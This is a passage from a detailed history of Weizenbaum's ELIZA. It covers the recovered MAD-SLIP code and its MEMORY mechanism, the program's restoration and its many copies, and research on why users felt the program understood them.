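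The recovered code settles the matter with a variable called LIMIT. It starts at 1, goes up by one with each input, and returns to 1 after 4. ELIZA can use a stored line only when LIMIT is 4, which happens at the user's 3rd, 7th, 11th and 15th inputs, and so on. The whole mechanism comes to this:

```
counter = 1; store = empty

for each input:
    add 1 to counter; if it is now 5, set it to 1
    scan the text for keywords
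    if there are none:
        if counter is 4 and store is not empty:
            print the oldest line in store and delete it
        otherwise: print the next remark from NONE
    otherwise:
        if the top keyword is MY:
            use the last word to choose a template
            add the transformed copy to the end of store
        answer the keyword as usual
```

The counter, LIMIT, also determines which reply the program prints when a text contains a keyword but fits none of that keyword's rules. Weizenbaum doesn't mention this use in his paper. The printed script has rules for "can I" and "can you", for instance, but none for "Birds can fly". For such cases the recovered program has four remarks that are not in the script: "PLEASE CONTINUE", "HMMM", "GO ON, PLEASE" and "I SEE". A user who opened the conversation with "Birds can fly" would get "HMMM".

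This code is slightly older than the version in the paper, so the counter could have changed in between, but the published conversation suggests that it didn't.

### "Bullies"

These are the inputs in that conversation that matter for MEMORY:

| Input | What the user types | Counter | What happens in MEMORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Well, my boyfriend made me come here. | 4 | ELIZA stores a line about the boyfriend |
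| 7 | Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother. | 4 | ELIZA stores a second line |
| 8 | My mother takes care of me. | 1 | ELIZA stores a third |
| 9 | My father. | 2 | ELIZA stores a fourth |
| 14 | My father is afraid of everybody. | 3 | ELIZA stores a fifth |
| 15 | Bullies. | 4 | ELIZA prints the oldest line |

The tenth input, "You are like my father in some ways", also contains MY, but LIKE outranks it, so ELIZA stores nothing.

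At the third input, the last word, HERE, selects the fourth template. ELIZA stores the finished question, which then waits through eleven more inputs.

When the user types "Bullies.", ELIZA looks up the word and finds that it isn't a keyword. The keystack is therefore empty when ELIZA reaches the full stop, and in that case it always deletes the preceding text, so "Bullies" is gone before it chooses a reply. The counter is at 4 and the store holds five lines, so the program prints the oldest, a question that begins DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH and ends YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. Lane and colleagues' restored program gave the same reply, so the older code accounts for both the timing and the wording.

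To a reader, this looks like the best moment of the session. The user began by complaining about men, and she has just described a father who is afraid of everybody. When she adds "Bullies", the therapist seems to recall a remark from much earlier and suggest that the boyfriend is a bully too. The reply seems relevant largely because the word THAT refers to whatever the user has just typed, so the template needs no information about it. The reply is also a question, which leaves her to decide whether there is a connection and what it might be.

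ELIZA would have given the same reply to any other word that isn't a keyword. If she had typed "Penguins", it would have asked whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend. If "Bullies" had come one input earlier or later, the counter would not have been at 4, and she would have read I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY.

Weizenbaum knew how the counter worked, so he could have placed the line there deliberately. The timing alone is weak evidence that he did, because a stray word would land on the right count one time in four. But he did have a choice of material, since Marino and Berry found that he had submitted two dialogues with the article. They describe the other as rather pedestrian.

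The next stored line would have spoiled the effect. It comes from "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother", where only "mother" follows MY. One template gives BUT YOUR MOTHER, which might just pass as a reply, but the other three produce fragments such as EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR MOTHER.

### Continuing a conversation and drawing conclusions

Weizenbaum wrote that the limits on ELIZA's "understanding" (again his quotation marks) came from the program itself, so he didn't think a better script could overcome them. His test for understanding, which he thought every teacher should know, was whether a student is able "to draw valid conclusions" from what he is told, rather than just keep a conversation going.

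Weizenbaum argued that to do this, a program must at least be able to store selected parts of what it reads. ELIZA throws away every input except the few that MEMORY transforms. The recovered code empties the list that holds the user's text before it reads the next input. Apart from changes someone makes to the script, only three things carry over from one input to the next: the stored lines, the LIMIT counter, and the numbers that record which reply each rule used last. A script can make ELIZA carry out very complicated calculations, but they work on the sentence the user has just typed.

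Weizenbaum added that storage was only part of the problem, and that much of the difficulty lay in selecting what to store. He gave the example of a man who mentions that he isn't married and later speaks of his wife. A better program would tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced, though he might simply be confused.

With the DOCTOR script, a newly started ELIZA would answer "I am not married" with IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE NOT MARRIED THAT YOU CAME TO ME, and then discard the user's sentence. If the user later typed "My wife is angry with me", it would print TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. It would store a copy of this second sentence because MY was the top keyword, but it could only print that copy, not draw inferences from it or compare it with the first sentence.

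Weizenbaum wanted a later ELIZA to build a model of each user, and he pointed to Robert Abelson and J. D. Carroll's work on simulating belief systems as a step towards this. Such a program could detect contradictions and rationalizations. He expected that conversations with it, unlike those with DOCTOR, would often turn into arguments.

His test separates holding a conversation from using what one is told. He also cited STUDENT, a program Daniel Bobrow had written for his doctorate at MIT to solve algebra problems stated in English. By Weizenbaum's test, STUDENT had a better claim to understanding its narrow subject than ELIZA had to understanding anything, although people would not have confided in it. The test is less helpful for dividing all programs into those that understand and those that don't, because a program may draw valid conclusions about one subject and none about another. Unlike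 today's language models, ELIZA is an easy case because it draws no conclusions.

Weizenbaum later stressed how much human conversation relies on partial understanding. In the McCorduck interview that Shrager quotes, he described someone at a cocktail party who doesn't fully follow a remark but still gives a suitable answer, and the conversation continues for quite a long time. He thought people had to do this even in serious discussion, and said, "It's not cheating." A person who bluffs this way has something in common with ELIZA, but usually understands part of the remark and can ask what the speaker meant if it starts to matter.

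### Hiding misunderstanding

ELIZA could not ask such a question. Weizenbaum wrote that one of its main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. A program meant to communicate effectively would have to reveal it, because people can only supply missing information if they know it is missing. He called this change of objective a precondition for building a useful system on ELIZA's principles.

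After "Bullies", for example, the kind of program he wanted might have asked the user whom she meant. Her answer would have given the program a fact worth keeping. ELIZA's question about the boyfriend made a better impression, but it could not help the program learn who the bullies were.

One of the NONE remarks, I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY, is true and may look like an admission. But it doesn't tell the user which word caused the trouble, and from a therapist it sounds like an invitation to say more. ELIZA prints it only because it is the next remark in the list, and on another occasion would answer the same user input with PLEASE GO ON.

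DOCTOR has one reply that states a limit, "I AM SORRY, I SPEAK ONLY ENGLISH." Its keywords are the names of four languages, such as DEUTSCH. A user who wrote in German, for example "Ich bin traurig" ("I am sad"), would get a remark from NONE instead.

Changing the objective would also have taken more than rewriting these remarks, because ELIZA can detect that a sentence has no keyword but not that it has misread a sentence. When it answers "I am not happy" with HOW HAVE I HELPED YOU TO BE HAPPY, a rule has matched and the procedure has worked as designed. Weizenbaum let users edit the script during a conversation, so they could repair such a rule, but only if they noticed the mistake themselves.

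Hay thinks that ELIZA and DOCTOR gradually got better at hiding their lack of understanding, "almost as if it was built without a plan". The NONE and MEMORY lists are the same in all three surviving scripts, so the improvement he describes came from the ordinary keywords and new features of the program.

### What the script assumed about the world

Weizenbaum allowed that the script contained some information about the real world. In his example, ELIZA answers "Everybody hates me" with CAN YOU THINK OF ANYONE IN PARTICULAR, a reply based on his hypothesis about what people mean by "everybody". He called the whole script, in a loose sense, a model of certain aspects of the world.

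Other entries contain similar assumptions. DOCTOR handles depression as a reason for sympathy and happiness as a possible result of treatment, and it has a list of words for family members. Weizenbaum thought that writing a script, like any programming, clearly showed the limits of the author's understanding of the subject. The family list is a small example, because it includes WIFE but not HUSBAND.

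These hypotheses were Weizenbaum's, and ELIZA could not judge when they applied. "Everybody needs oxygen" triggers the same rule as "Everybody hates me", and the first reply on the rule's list is REALLY, EVERYBODY.

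## The lost source code, its recovery and the copies

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper describes ELIZA's procedure and prints the whole DOCTOR script, but he never published the program itself. Berry and colleagues think this is typical of computer science, which tends to keep manuals and formal descriptions and lose the printouts. People elsewhere who wanted an ELIZA usually had to write their own, and for about fifty years anybody who saw ELIZA saw only these copies.

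The original ELIZA was written in MAD-SLIP. MAD, the Michigan Algorithm Decoder, was a programming language that many large computers of the time could run, and Weizenbaum had added his SLIP functions to it. Other languages soon displaced both MAD and SLIP.

### Two copies that travelled

Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), read the paper soon after it came out. He wanted to learn Lisp, John McCarthy's list-processing language, which AI researchers were adopting. Cosell later recalled thinking "I bet I could write something to do that", and he wrote his version from the paper, without seeing Weizenbaum's code.

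BBN then became the main technical contractor for the ARPANET, the Defense Department network that grew into the internet. According to Lane and colleagues, BBN's Lisp spread from site to site over the network, and Cosell's program went with it. The IBM 7094 that ran Weizenbaum's version was never connected to it. Even at MIT, AI Lab students could use Cosell's copy a few floors away from the original, and many of them later taught AI elsewhere. Shrager remembers that for a while the lab's computer sent any command typed without a leading colon to an ELIZA, which answered it.

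The other copy reached the public in 1977, when the hobbyist magazine *Creative Computing* printed an ELIZA in BASIC, the language that came with most home computers. It appeared under Steve North's name, but Shrager had written it in 1973, when he was, he told the podcast CoRecursive, a "bad BASIC software engineer at 13". The program took up only a couple of pages, so readers could type it in themselves. The Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 all went on sale in 1977.

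Hundreds of versions descend from it. ELIZAGEN records one that Radio Shack sold on cassette in 1979, which gave a diagnosis when the user typed "Goodbye", and another that Arnold Trembley wrote in COBOL in 2017.

People who had only seen Cosell's program assumed that ELIZA was written in Lisp. Skimming the 1966 paper wouldn't have changed their minds, because they would have found no MAD-SLIP code in it, only several pages of script that looked exactly like Lisp. SLIP and Lisp both write lists with nested parentheses. According to *Eliza Clones*, a catalogue of these programs, North's text in *Creative Computing* credited the Lisp version to Weizenbaum. As late as 2011, the online history *Eliza Part 1* also gave the language as Lisp before its author corrected it.

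### The folder in the archive

In 2021 Shrager went through Weizenbaum's papers remotely with Myles Crowley, an archivist at MIT. They started with a box labelled "Computer conversations", and the first folder they opened contained a listing of ELIZA in MAD-SLIP. Weizenbaum's estate let them release it into the public domain. The main program is only about 230 lines long and has no comments. Shrager writes in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* that it first looked like gibberish to him.

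The listing soon cleared Weizenbaum of a charge of cheating. Peter Millican, an Oxford philosopher, had noticed that the "Bullies" reply in the published conversation uses the last of the four MEMORY templates, although it was the first line the program had retrieved. He concluded that Weizenbaum had rearranged the templates to make the dialogue more impressive. Hay replied that the paper describes the choice as random, so the last template could have come up by chance. The listing showed that both were wrong, because the program had chosen the fourth template based on the last word of the user's sentence.

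The listing is older than the program in the paper, however, and lacks several of its features:

- PRE, which rewrites a sentence before following a link
- the keystack, and with it NEWKEY, which moves on to the next keyword
- links in place of a reply, although a link can still replace a whole rule, as in `(HOW (=WHAT))`

Nobody could tell from reading the printout whether this early version worked. It might have been an abandoned draft full of bugs.

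### Running it again

Rupert Lane, who restores early operating systems, and the rest of the group decided to run ELIZA in its original computing environment. Enthusiasts had already written an emulator that makes a modern computer behave like an IBM 7094, and they had a working copy of CTSS, MIT's time-sharing system, to run on it.

The code for ELIZA and everything it depended on came to about 2,600 lines. Text-recognition software couldn't handle the faded print and abbreviated commands, so Hay and Arthur Schwarz typed most of it in by hand. Lane then fed each file to the old compiler, which caught many of their typing errors.

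Some functions were missing altogether. One of them, INLST, belonged to the routines that match sentences and assemble replies, so the group wrote a replacement based on what a similar function did in Fortran versions of SLIP. They could not find another, LETTER, in any manual, so they studied the code that used it, worked out that it sorted characters into 14 classes, and wrote a replacement.

The first time the program started, it read the script, accepted "Men are all alike" and crashed. After much searching they traced the fault to a single missing zero in a low-level routine. On 21 December 2024 Lane announced that ELIZA was running on CTSS again, and this time it answered IN WHAT WAY.

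By the group's count, 96% of the running code is exactly what they found. They tested it with the script from the 1966 paper, since no conversation survives for either of the scripts attached to the printout. Two replies went wrong because that script was newer than the program:

| Input | Published reply | Restored program |
|---|---|---|
| The line about what her boyfriend says, which contains "I'm" | I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED | Garbled text beginning with PRE, sometimes followed by a crash a few turns later |
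| You are like my father in some ways. | WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE | = DIT |

In both cases the program printed an instruction it should have carried out. Typing "I am" instead of "I'm" avoided the first problem. The other thirteen replies matched, which is good evidence that the printout is a working program closely related to the published one.

Running ELIZA also exposed a bug that the group thinks it would probably not have found by reading the code. The program crashes on input that contains numbers, such as "you are 999 today". SLIP wrongly treats the number as a pointer, the address of a place in memory, and ELIZA then accesses whatever is at that address. The group left the bug in because fixing it would have meant changing the core code. Anyone can download and run the group's version. In 2026 Steven Goodwin presented a line-by-line translation of the MAD-SLIP code into JavaScript.

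### Teaching ELIZA to say hello

Weizenbaum wrote that a "teacher" could improve ELIZA's English but said almost nothing about how. The recovered code contains a complete teaching mode. A user who types a plus sign gets the reply PLEASE INSTRUCT ME and can then give seven commands. ADD and APPEND add a new rule or reply, SUBST replaces a reply, RANK changes a keyword's rank, TYPE and DISPLA print the rules, and START returns to the conversation. The user can also add a rule without leaving the conversation by typing an asterisk.

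Lane and colleagues print a session in which the user teaches the program the word "hi", which DOCTOR doesn't have:

1. The user types an asterisk and `hi`, followed by two rules: `((hi eliza) (how do you do))` and `((hi 0) (hello from 2))`.
2. "Hi eliza" now fits the first rule and brings HOW DO YOU DO.
3. "Hi there you fun program you" fits only the second. Part 2 is everything after "hi", with the pronouns swapped, so the program prints HELLO FROM THERE I FUN PROGRAM I.
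4. The user types a plus sign and then `subst hi (hello from 2) (goodbye 2)`, which changes the second reply.
5. After START, the user tries "hi to all my friends". The program prints YOUR FRIENDS, because MY has rank 2 and the new keyword has rank 0.
6. The user goes back into teaching mode and types `rank hi 9`.
7. The same greeting now brings GOODBYE TO ALL YOUR FRIENDS.

If the user then enters a blank line, the program asks for a number and saves the altered script to disk under it.

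Teaching ELIZA in this exchange is another way of writing its script. The "teacher" has to know the notation, notice that the reply in step 5 is wrong and work out that rank is the cause. ELIZA learns nothing from the conversation itself. Lane and colleagues suspect that Weizenbaum dropped the teaching mode because CTSS had text editors that served the same purpose, and the 1966 paper does describe a command, missing from the recovered code, that calls an editor from inside ELIZA. *The Mystery of ELIZA's Teachability* found no later copy that let its users teach it.

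### What a script could compute

*The ELIZA Blog* credits Hay and Millican with the proof that ELIZA is Turing complete, meaning that a script can make it imitate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table specifies, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

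It isn't hard to see how a script might do this. Let the words of the text be the tape, with the word HEAD in front of the symbol that the machine is reading, and let each state be a keyword. Suppose the table says that in state RED, on reading a zero, the machine writes a one, moves right and goes into state BLUE. As a script entry, that is:

`(RED ((0 HEAD ZERO 0) (PRE (1 ONE HEAD 4) (=BLUE))))`

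If the text is ONE HEAD ZERO ONE, part 1 is the first ONE and part 4 is the last ONE. PRE builds the new text ONE ONE HEAD ONE, and the link passes it to the rules for BLUE. ELIZA prints nothing until it reaches a rule with an ordinary reply, so one typed sentence can set off any number of steps. anthay provides several working scripts that run Turing machines. The result applies to the 1966 version. This construction would fail on the recovered version because it has no PRE.

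Given unlimited time and memory, then, some script could make ELIZA compute anything a modern chatbot computes. The proof doesn't provide that script or make it practical to write. Weizenbaum evidently found the rules a poor way to calculate, since he added a separate evaluator for mathematical expressions to the next version. He explained that the earlier system could "do very little other than generate plausible responses".

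The proof qualifies his view that a better script could not overcome ELIZA's limits. A script could, in theory, draw valid conclusions from what the user had just typed, provided the input was a single phrase with no full stops or commas. ELIZA would still discard just as much between inputs.

### Five versions

The evaluator belongs to a part of ELIZA's history that few people knew about before the archive work. Berry (2024), in *ELIZA version variation*, distinguishes at least five versions:

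| Version | What was different | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1965a | Ended phrases only at full stops and commas | Flowcharts in the MIT archive |
| 1965b | Also ended them at "but" | The recovered source code |
| 1966 | Had the keystack and NEWKEY | Weizenbaum's 1966 paper |
| 1967 | Evaluated expressions and held three scripts at once | Weizenbaum's 1967 paper and surviving scripts |
| 1968 onwards | Ran scripts with much more elaborate programming | A 1968 description and later scripts |

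*Inventing ELIZA*, which MIT Press published in July 2026, follows the program through these years. Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026) calls the book the first comprehensive critical study of ELIZA. The book, written by eight authors, prints the recovered source code alongside scripts that had been missing for decades. It uses critical code studies, a method of reading source code in its historical setting and as closely as a critic reads a literary text.

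Their main addition is the later ELIZA, which did more than imitate a therapist. Teachers at MIT and Harvard used it in education. Its scripts could use a built-in programming language, OPL, to do sums and pass the conversation to another script. One script, ARITHM, answered calculations in the middle of a conversation. Others covered the physics of a lift or a paradox in relativity.

The evidence for the later versions is thinner than for the 1965 program, because only 1965b survives as source code. Researchers have reconstructed the later versions from scripts, printed output, progress reports and user documentation, and they hope to find the rest of the code on old CTSS backup tapes. They sometimes give the program too much credit. Berry and colleagues write that the keystack and NEWKEY gave the 1966 version "sophisticated contextual memory", but the keystack holds keywords from only one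 input, and the 1965 code already had MEMORY.

### What the copies left out

Shrager has tried to work out how the copies are related by treating them like biological species. ELIZAGEN's *The Genealogy of ELIZA* covers 27 programs from 1965 to 2025, in eight languages. A language model proposed a list of features, people edited it, and each program was scored as having or lacking 13 of them. Software from evolutionary biology then searched for the family tree that required the fewest changes.

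Cosell's Lisp version has all 13 features, as do several other early copies and Hay's C++ reconstruction. The BASIC versions sit on a separate branch with most of the Python and JavaScript ones. These typically dropped three things:

- **Keyword priority.** Without ranks, a program has no reason to prefer EVERYBODY to I in "I know everybody laughed at me".
- **Memory.** "Bullies" can then bring only a stock remark.
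- **Backtracking**, which means trying another way of dividing a sentence when the first fails. The rule `(0 YOU 1 ME)` should fit "you know you hate me", but only if the program gives up on the first "you" and tries the second.

Some copies lost more of ELIZA's features. Trembley's COBOL version also has no wildcards or word classes, and its script is part of the program. Pitman's Lisp version kept memory but also built the script into the program. Users of these copies could not have guessed that the therapist was only one of many possible roles.

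The tree is a draft and needs caution. As a check, Shrager included a file utility unrelated to conversation, and it ended up in the middle of the ELIZAs, so the features measure pattern matching in general. The table also has contradictory entries for Trembley's program, which is listed as recalling memories in order but having no memory rules. The list of missing features is more reliable than the branches because it depends on what is in each program, not on who copied whom. However, "complete" means complete only on these 13 points, which don't include teaching.

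Nobody has counted ELIZA's users, but most people who have used "ELIZA" since 1977 probably used a reduced copy, because the BASIC version and its descendants spread so widely. Their impression that ELIZA was crude comes partly from the copy's limitations. AI researchers mostly had Cosell's version, which was much closer to the original, so they were mainly wrong about the programming language of the original. Shrager argues that the Lisp copy also led them to mistake a research platform for an attempt at AI. That may be so, but the 1966 paper's therapist example and discussion of Turing's test could have given them the same idea.

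The copies also complicate the evidence about users. One of the best-known stories of someone mistaking ELIZA for a person comes from BBN, and it involved Cosell's program rather than Weizenbaum's original.

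## Why ELIZA seemed to understand

ELIZA's rules explain every word it printed, but not why anyone felt understood. Weizenbaum looked to the users to explain that feeling. He wrote in 1966 that they do much to "clothe ELIZA's responses in vestments of plausibility". His own choices helped them do so, starting with the decision to have ELIZA play a therapist.

### A role in which ignorance costs nothing

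Suppose a patient tells a psychiatrist that he went for a long boat ride, and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats." Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient wouldn't conclude that the psychiatrist knew nothing about boats. He would assume that the psychiatrist had some purpose for steering the conversation that way. In the McCorduck interview that Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum's example was a psychiatrist who asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco. Nobody wonders how such a smart man can be ignorant of the fleet, because the psychiatrist is asking in order to hear what the patient has to say about it.

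DOCTOR, ELIZA's therapist script, can answer "What time is it" with WHY DO YOU ASK, which is a normal thing for a therapist to say. Few other jobs would hide a program's lack of knowledge this way. A ticket clerk, for example, is expected to know when the train leaves.

The published conversation shows how little knowledge ELIZA needed to play a therapist. Of its fifteen replies, eleven are questions, one is a request to hear more about the user's family, and two just repeat what she typed. The only reply that adds new information is "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED", a claim about the therapist's feelings that the user cannot check.

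Eleven of the fifteen replies (not the same eleven) also contain words she has typed, such as BOYFRIEND or SOME HELP. This keeps the replies on her subject and in her vocabulary, and it leaves her little to disagree with. In ordinary conversation, repeating someone's remark with the pronouns correctly changed is decent evidence that the speaker understood it. ELIZA can repeat a remark this way without understanding it, like Weizenbaum's foreigner with the good ear. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, adds that the program seemed consistently supportive because it mirrored users' thoughts.

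Users also got instructions. The 1966 paper mentions only that ELIZA works best with people who have been told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) describes stricter instructions. First-time users had to imagine they had a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were really talking to one, and never leave that role. When they left it, the replies got worse remarkably quickly. Weizenbaum thought human conversations fail in the same way when one person's assumptions about the other stop being valid, and that many comedies of error depend on this.

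### What the user adds

According to Weizenbaum, assuming that a reply has a purpose benefits the user by preserving "his sense of being heard and understood". The user then defends this impression by crediting the partner with background knowledge, insight and an ability to reason. The user infers these qualities, which are not in the replies themselves. Weizenbaum noted that the impression can be illusory even when the partner is a person.

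An odd reply can leave the illusion of understanding intact. If the user can't easily make sense of it, he may come up with a more complicated explanation, which can make his partner look cleverer than before. A user who mentions a dream about her mother and a computer, and reads DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU, might decide that the therapist has noticed something she missed. But Weizenbaum thought the illusion had limits. When the explanations become too elaborate or contradict one another, the user may decide that the partner isn't so smart after all.

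People who read ELIZA's conversations, like those who took part in them, supply some of the coherence themselves. In 1967 Weizenbaum reprinted the famous conversation and told readers who had found it smooth and natural that they had gone a long way towards confirming his point. Every ELIZA reply except the last responds only to the line just before it, so readers had supplied any other continuity they noticed.

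Weizenbaum explained what was missing by comparing a conversation to a tree in which topics branch into subtopics. Two physicists trying to understand an experiment go down one branch, come back and try another, and they have probably succeeded when they are again discussing what they started with. Cocktail-party chatter runs in nearly a straight line, moving from subject to subject and rarely returning to an earlier one. Weizenbaum called such talk inconsequential because nothing in it affects a question raised before.

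This comparison explains more about ELIZA than his later remark to McCorduck about bluffing one's way through a party. A guest who remembers nothing from ten minutes ago can get by at a party if nobody needs the conversation to achieve anything, but would soon struggle to talk with the physicists.

### Advice from a table of random numbers

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who later studied conversations with ELIZA itself, had already shown how much of this work people will do for a partner who contributes almost nothing. Garfinkel (2019), in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, a paper he wrote for a congress in 1959, describes a demonstration with ten undergraduates. They believed that the Department of Psychiatry was looking for alternatives to psychotherapy as a way of giving people advice. It went like this:

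1. The student explained the background to a serious personal problem to a "counselor" in the next room, over an intercom.
2. He asked a question that the counselor could answer with yes or no.
3. After a standard pause, the counselor gave the next answer on a list drawn up beforehand from a table of random numbers.
4. The student unplugged the intercom, recorded his thoughts about the answer, plugged it back in and asked another question. This continued for at least ten questions.
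5. He then summed up his impressions of the whole exchange.

All ten students got through the conversation without difficulty and reported on the "advice" they had received. The two conversations that Garfinkel printed have the same first nine answers: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. One student took them as guidance on dating a girl of another religion, and the other as guidance on his physics degree.

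The first student, who was Jewish, asked whether he should continue dating the girl, and the counselor said no. The student thought an outsider might see things he couldn't. Two questions later he got a yes he hadn't expected, and decided that the counselor didn't know his father well enough. So he attributed one answer to the counselor's better view and another to the counselor's ignorance, without losing any respect for the counselor.

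He later asked whether he and the girl, if they married, should tell their children about the religious difference or let them believe the family had always shared one religion. The reply was "no", which doesn't answer the question, but he said he agreed because the children would be bound to find out. In his summary, he said the counselor had been "fully meditating" over his problems. He also said, "I heard what I wanted to hear in most of the situations".

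The physics student was first told that he could improve his study habits and get his degree, and later that he could do neither. He accepted the later answers, and when he asked whether he should quit school, the answer on the list was yes. In the end he called it "rather foolish" to keep working towards a degree.

Garfinkel explained this with a term from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, the "documentary method of interpretation". A person treats each thing he sees or hears as a sign of an underlying pattern, and uses what he thinks he knows of the pattern to interpret the next sign. The students assumed there was advice behind the answers. When an answer made no sense, they waited for a later one to clear it up or changed their minds about what they had asked. If two answers clashed, they assumed the counselor had learned more or changed his mind. The demonstration is best known from the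 book chapter *Common sense knowledge of social structures* (Garfinkel, 1967). In it, Garfinkel writes that an investigator often has to wait for later events to learn what he is looking at now.

He also found that students very commonly credited the counselor with the thought in their own question, a finding that applies especially well to ELIZA. When the physics student asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study, the counselor answered only "no", but the student reported, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study." ELIZA copies the user's words into its replies, so users don't even have to make that step themselves.

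Suspecting a trick helped students less than one might expect. They tended to stop worrying if the answers made good sense, especially when the answers matched what they already wanted to do. They found randomness very hard to grasp. Those who thought of deception were still looking for a pattern, and they heard a pattern of deceit in the answers.

Garfinkel's demonstration had ten students and no comparison group, and he chose which conversations to print, so it can't show how common any of this is. Yes and no also always have the right form for a yes-or-no question, whereas ELIZA can print IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE ANGRY WITH I THAT YOU CAME TO ME. The larger difference is that the students believed they had a human counselor, because the experimenters had told them so, and it was reasonable for them to look for meaning in his replies. The demonstration shows how people can build a course of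 advice out of nearly nothing, but it doesn't explain why someone who knows that the partner is a program would make the effort to interpret its replies.

### Why people look for a point

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave a more exact account of how people interpret a single reply. He argued that they assume both speakers are cooperating, meaning that each says what the purpose of the conversation requires at that moment. Under his maxims, speakers should say enough but not too much, avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

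The interesting cases are replies that seem to break a maxim. A driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the garage were closed, so the driver infers that, as far as the passer-by knows, it is open and has petrol to sell, although the passer-by said neither.

ELIZA's user can reason in the same way. She types "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother" and reads TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. She has suggested a plan, and the reply ignores it. If the reply is relevant all the same, the therapist must think that her trouble with her mother has something to do with the rest of the family. This is a perfectly good inference about a human therapist. It fails here because ELIZA's family rule takes no account of what the sentence says about the relative. (Weizenbaum did have a purpose when he wrote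 the rule, so she isn't completely wrong to look for one, but he had never seen her sentence.)

Grice was analysing conversation between people, and his account doesn't require the user to be foolish. Shrager similarly argues that ELIZA's illusion, like stage magic, depends on the interpretation people do all the time and couldn't function without, rather than on an abnormal cognitive error. He adds that misinterpretation is common and usually easy to correct. That is true between people, who can say "No, I meant your sister", but ELIZA never corrects a user's interpretation, so a wrong one can last the whole conversation.

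Neither Grice nor Garfinkel says much about which people will treat a machine this way, or when. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to answer that in *On Seeing Human* (2007), a theory of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human. They proposed three factors:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first. They use it unless they have another account of the thing and think to apply it.
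- **Effectance motivation.** People want to understand and predict what is around them, and treating something as a person gives them a quick way to do so.
- **Sociality motivation.** People want company, and those who lack it are more likely to find it in things.

All three fit ELIZA. Its English sentences and therapist's manner bring human therapists to mind, the user has to make sense of the replies to continue, and a person with a problem may badly want someone to talk to. But the theory fits so easily after the fact that ELIZA gives it little support. The theory's predictions about differences between people are more useful. Other things being equal, a programmer who has read the script should be less inclined to anthropomorphize ELIZA than a visitor who hasn't, and a lonely visitor more inclined than a sociable one. Weizenbaum's observations are too scattered to test either prediction.

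### The "ELIZA effect"

Accounts often credit the term "ELIZA effect" to Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who taught courses on computers and society with Weizenbaum in the 1970s. The term was already in use by 1995, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* that this type of illusion was "generally known" by that name. He defined it as people's susceptibility to reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, especially words, put together by computers. In his simplest example, a cash machine displays THANK YOU and a naive customer thinks it is grateful.

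Hofstadter worried more about his colleagues than about ordinary users. Researchers and journalists had credited programs with making an analogy between the flow of heat and the flow of water. He objected that such a program doesn't know that water is wet, or even a liquid. It matches two sparse data structures. Some of their labels are spelled like English words, and readers supply the meaning.

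Programmers also used the term "ELIZA effect" more loosely. FOLDOC's *ELIZA effect* (1997), an online dictionary entry that came from the hackers' Jargon File, defines it as the tendency to attach associations from earlier experience to terms. Using "+" for addition takes advantage of this tendency. The entry calls the effect a good thing when designing a programming language, but warns that it can hide serious shortcomings in an AI system.

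Turkle uses the term "ELIZA effect" differently. She thinks the students trusted ELIZA because they didn't trust the people who would understand them, and that their trust had little to do with what they expected the program to understand. Her other examples include a graduate student who would have traded her boyfriend for a sophisticated robot if it could produce "caring behavior". The student wanted to feel that somebody was there and said she would be happy to help produce the illusion herself, so unlike Hofstadter's colleagues, she wasn't mistaken about the machine.

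So the term covers at least four things:

| What the user does | An example | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the partner is human | The people Weizenbaum found "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not | The user says that a person is typing |
| Believes the program understands | A user who knows it is a program but thinks it has grasped her problem | She expects it to draw conclusions from what she has typed |
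| Feels understood | A user who comes away relieved, whatever she thinks of the program | She reports the feeling when someone asks about it separately from her beliefs |
| Behaves as if the program understood | A user who follows the instruction to pretend | Her behaviour, which is compatible with any belief |

Any of these can occur without some of the others. Garfinkel's students were right that the voice on the intercom was human but wrong that it was responding to their questions. The third can persist even after someone learns facts that would correct the first two, much as two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them. Weizenbaum's phrase "illusion of understanding" doesn't distinguish the second from the third. In 1967 he suggested that people feel understood when the other person asks questions that seem relevant and finally answers their question or solves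 their problem. DOCTOR can ask questions that seem relevant, but it almost never answers the user's question or solves their problem.

The distinction affects what one should expect from an explanation. Weizenbaum hoped that publishing ELIZA's rules would dispel the illusion, and it might correct a false belief, but even a clear explanation can leave people's responses much the same. Turkle and her colleagues showed thirty children the inner workings of Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Its main developer spent half an hour with each child, explaining how it tracked eyes and imitated movement. Within minutes, the children were again treating Cog as a playmate and competing for its attention. They were between five and thirteen, and Cog had a body that moved, so adults typing to ELIZA might behave differently.

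### Were users playing along?

Perhaps most users were never taken in. Turkle at first held a similar view. She thought that ELIZA in the 1970s was so simple and transparent that its users could see how it differed from a person and chose to talk to it as if it were one anyway. This seemed to her no more threatening than keeping an interactive diary.

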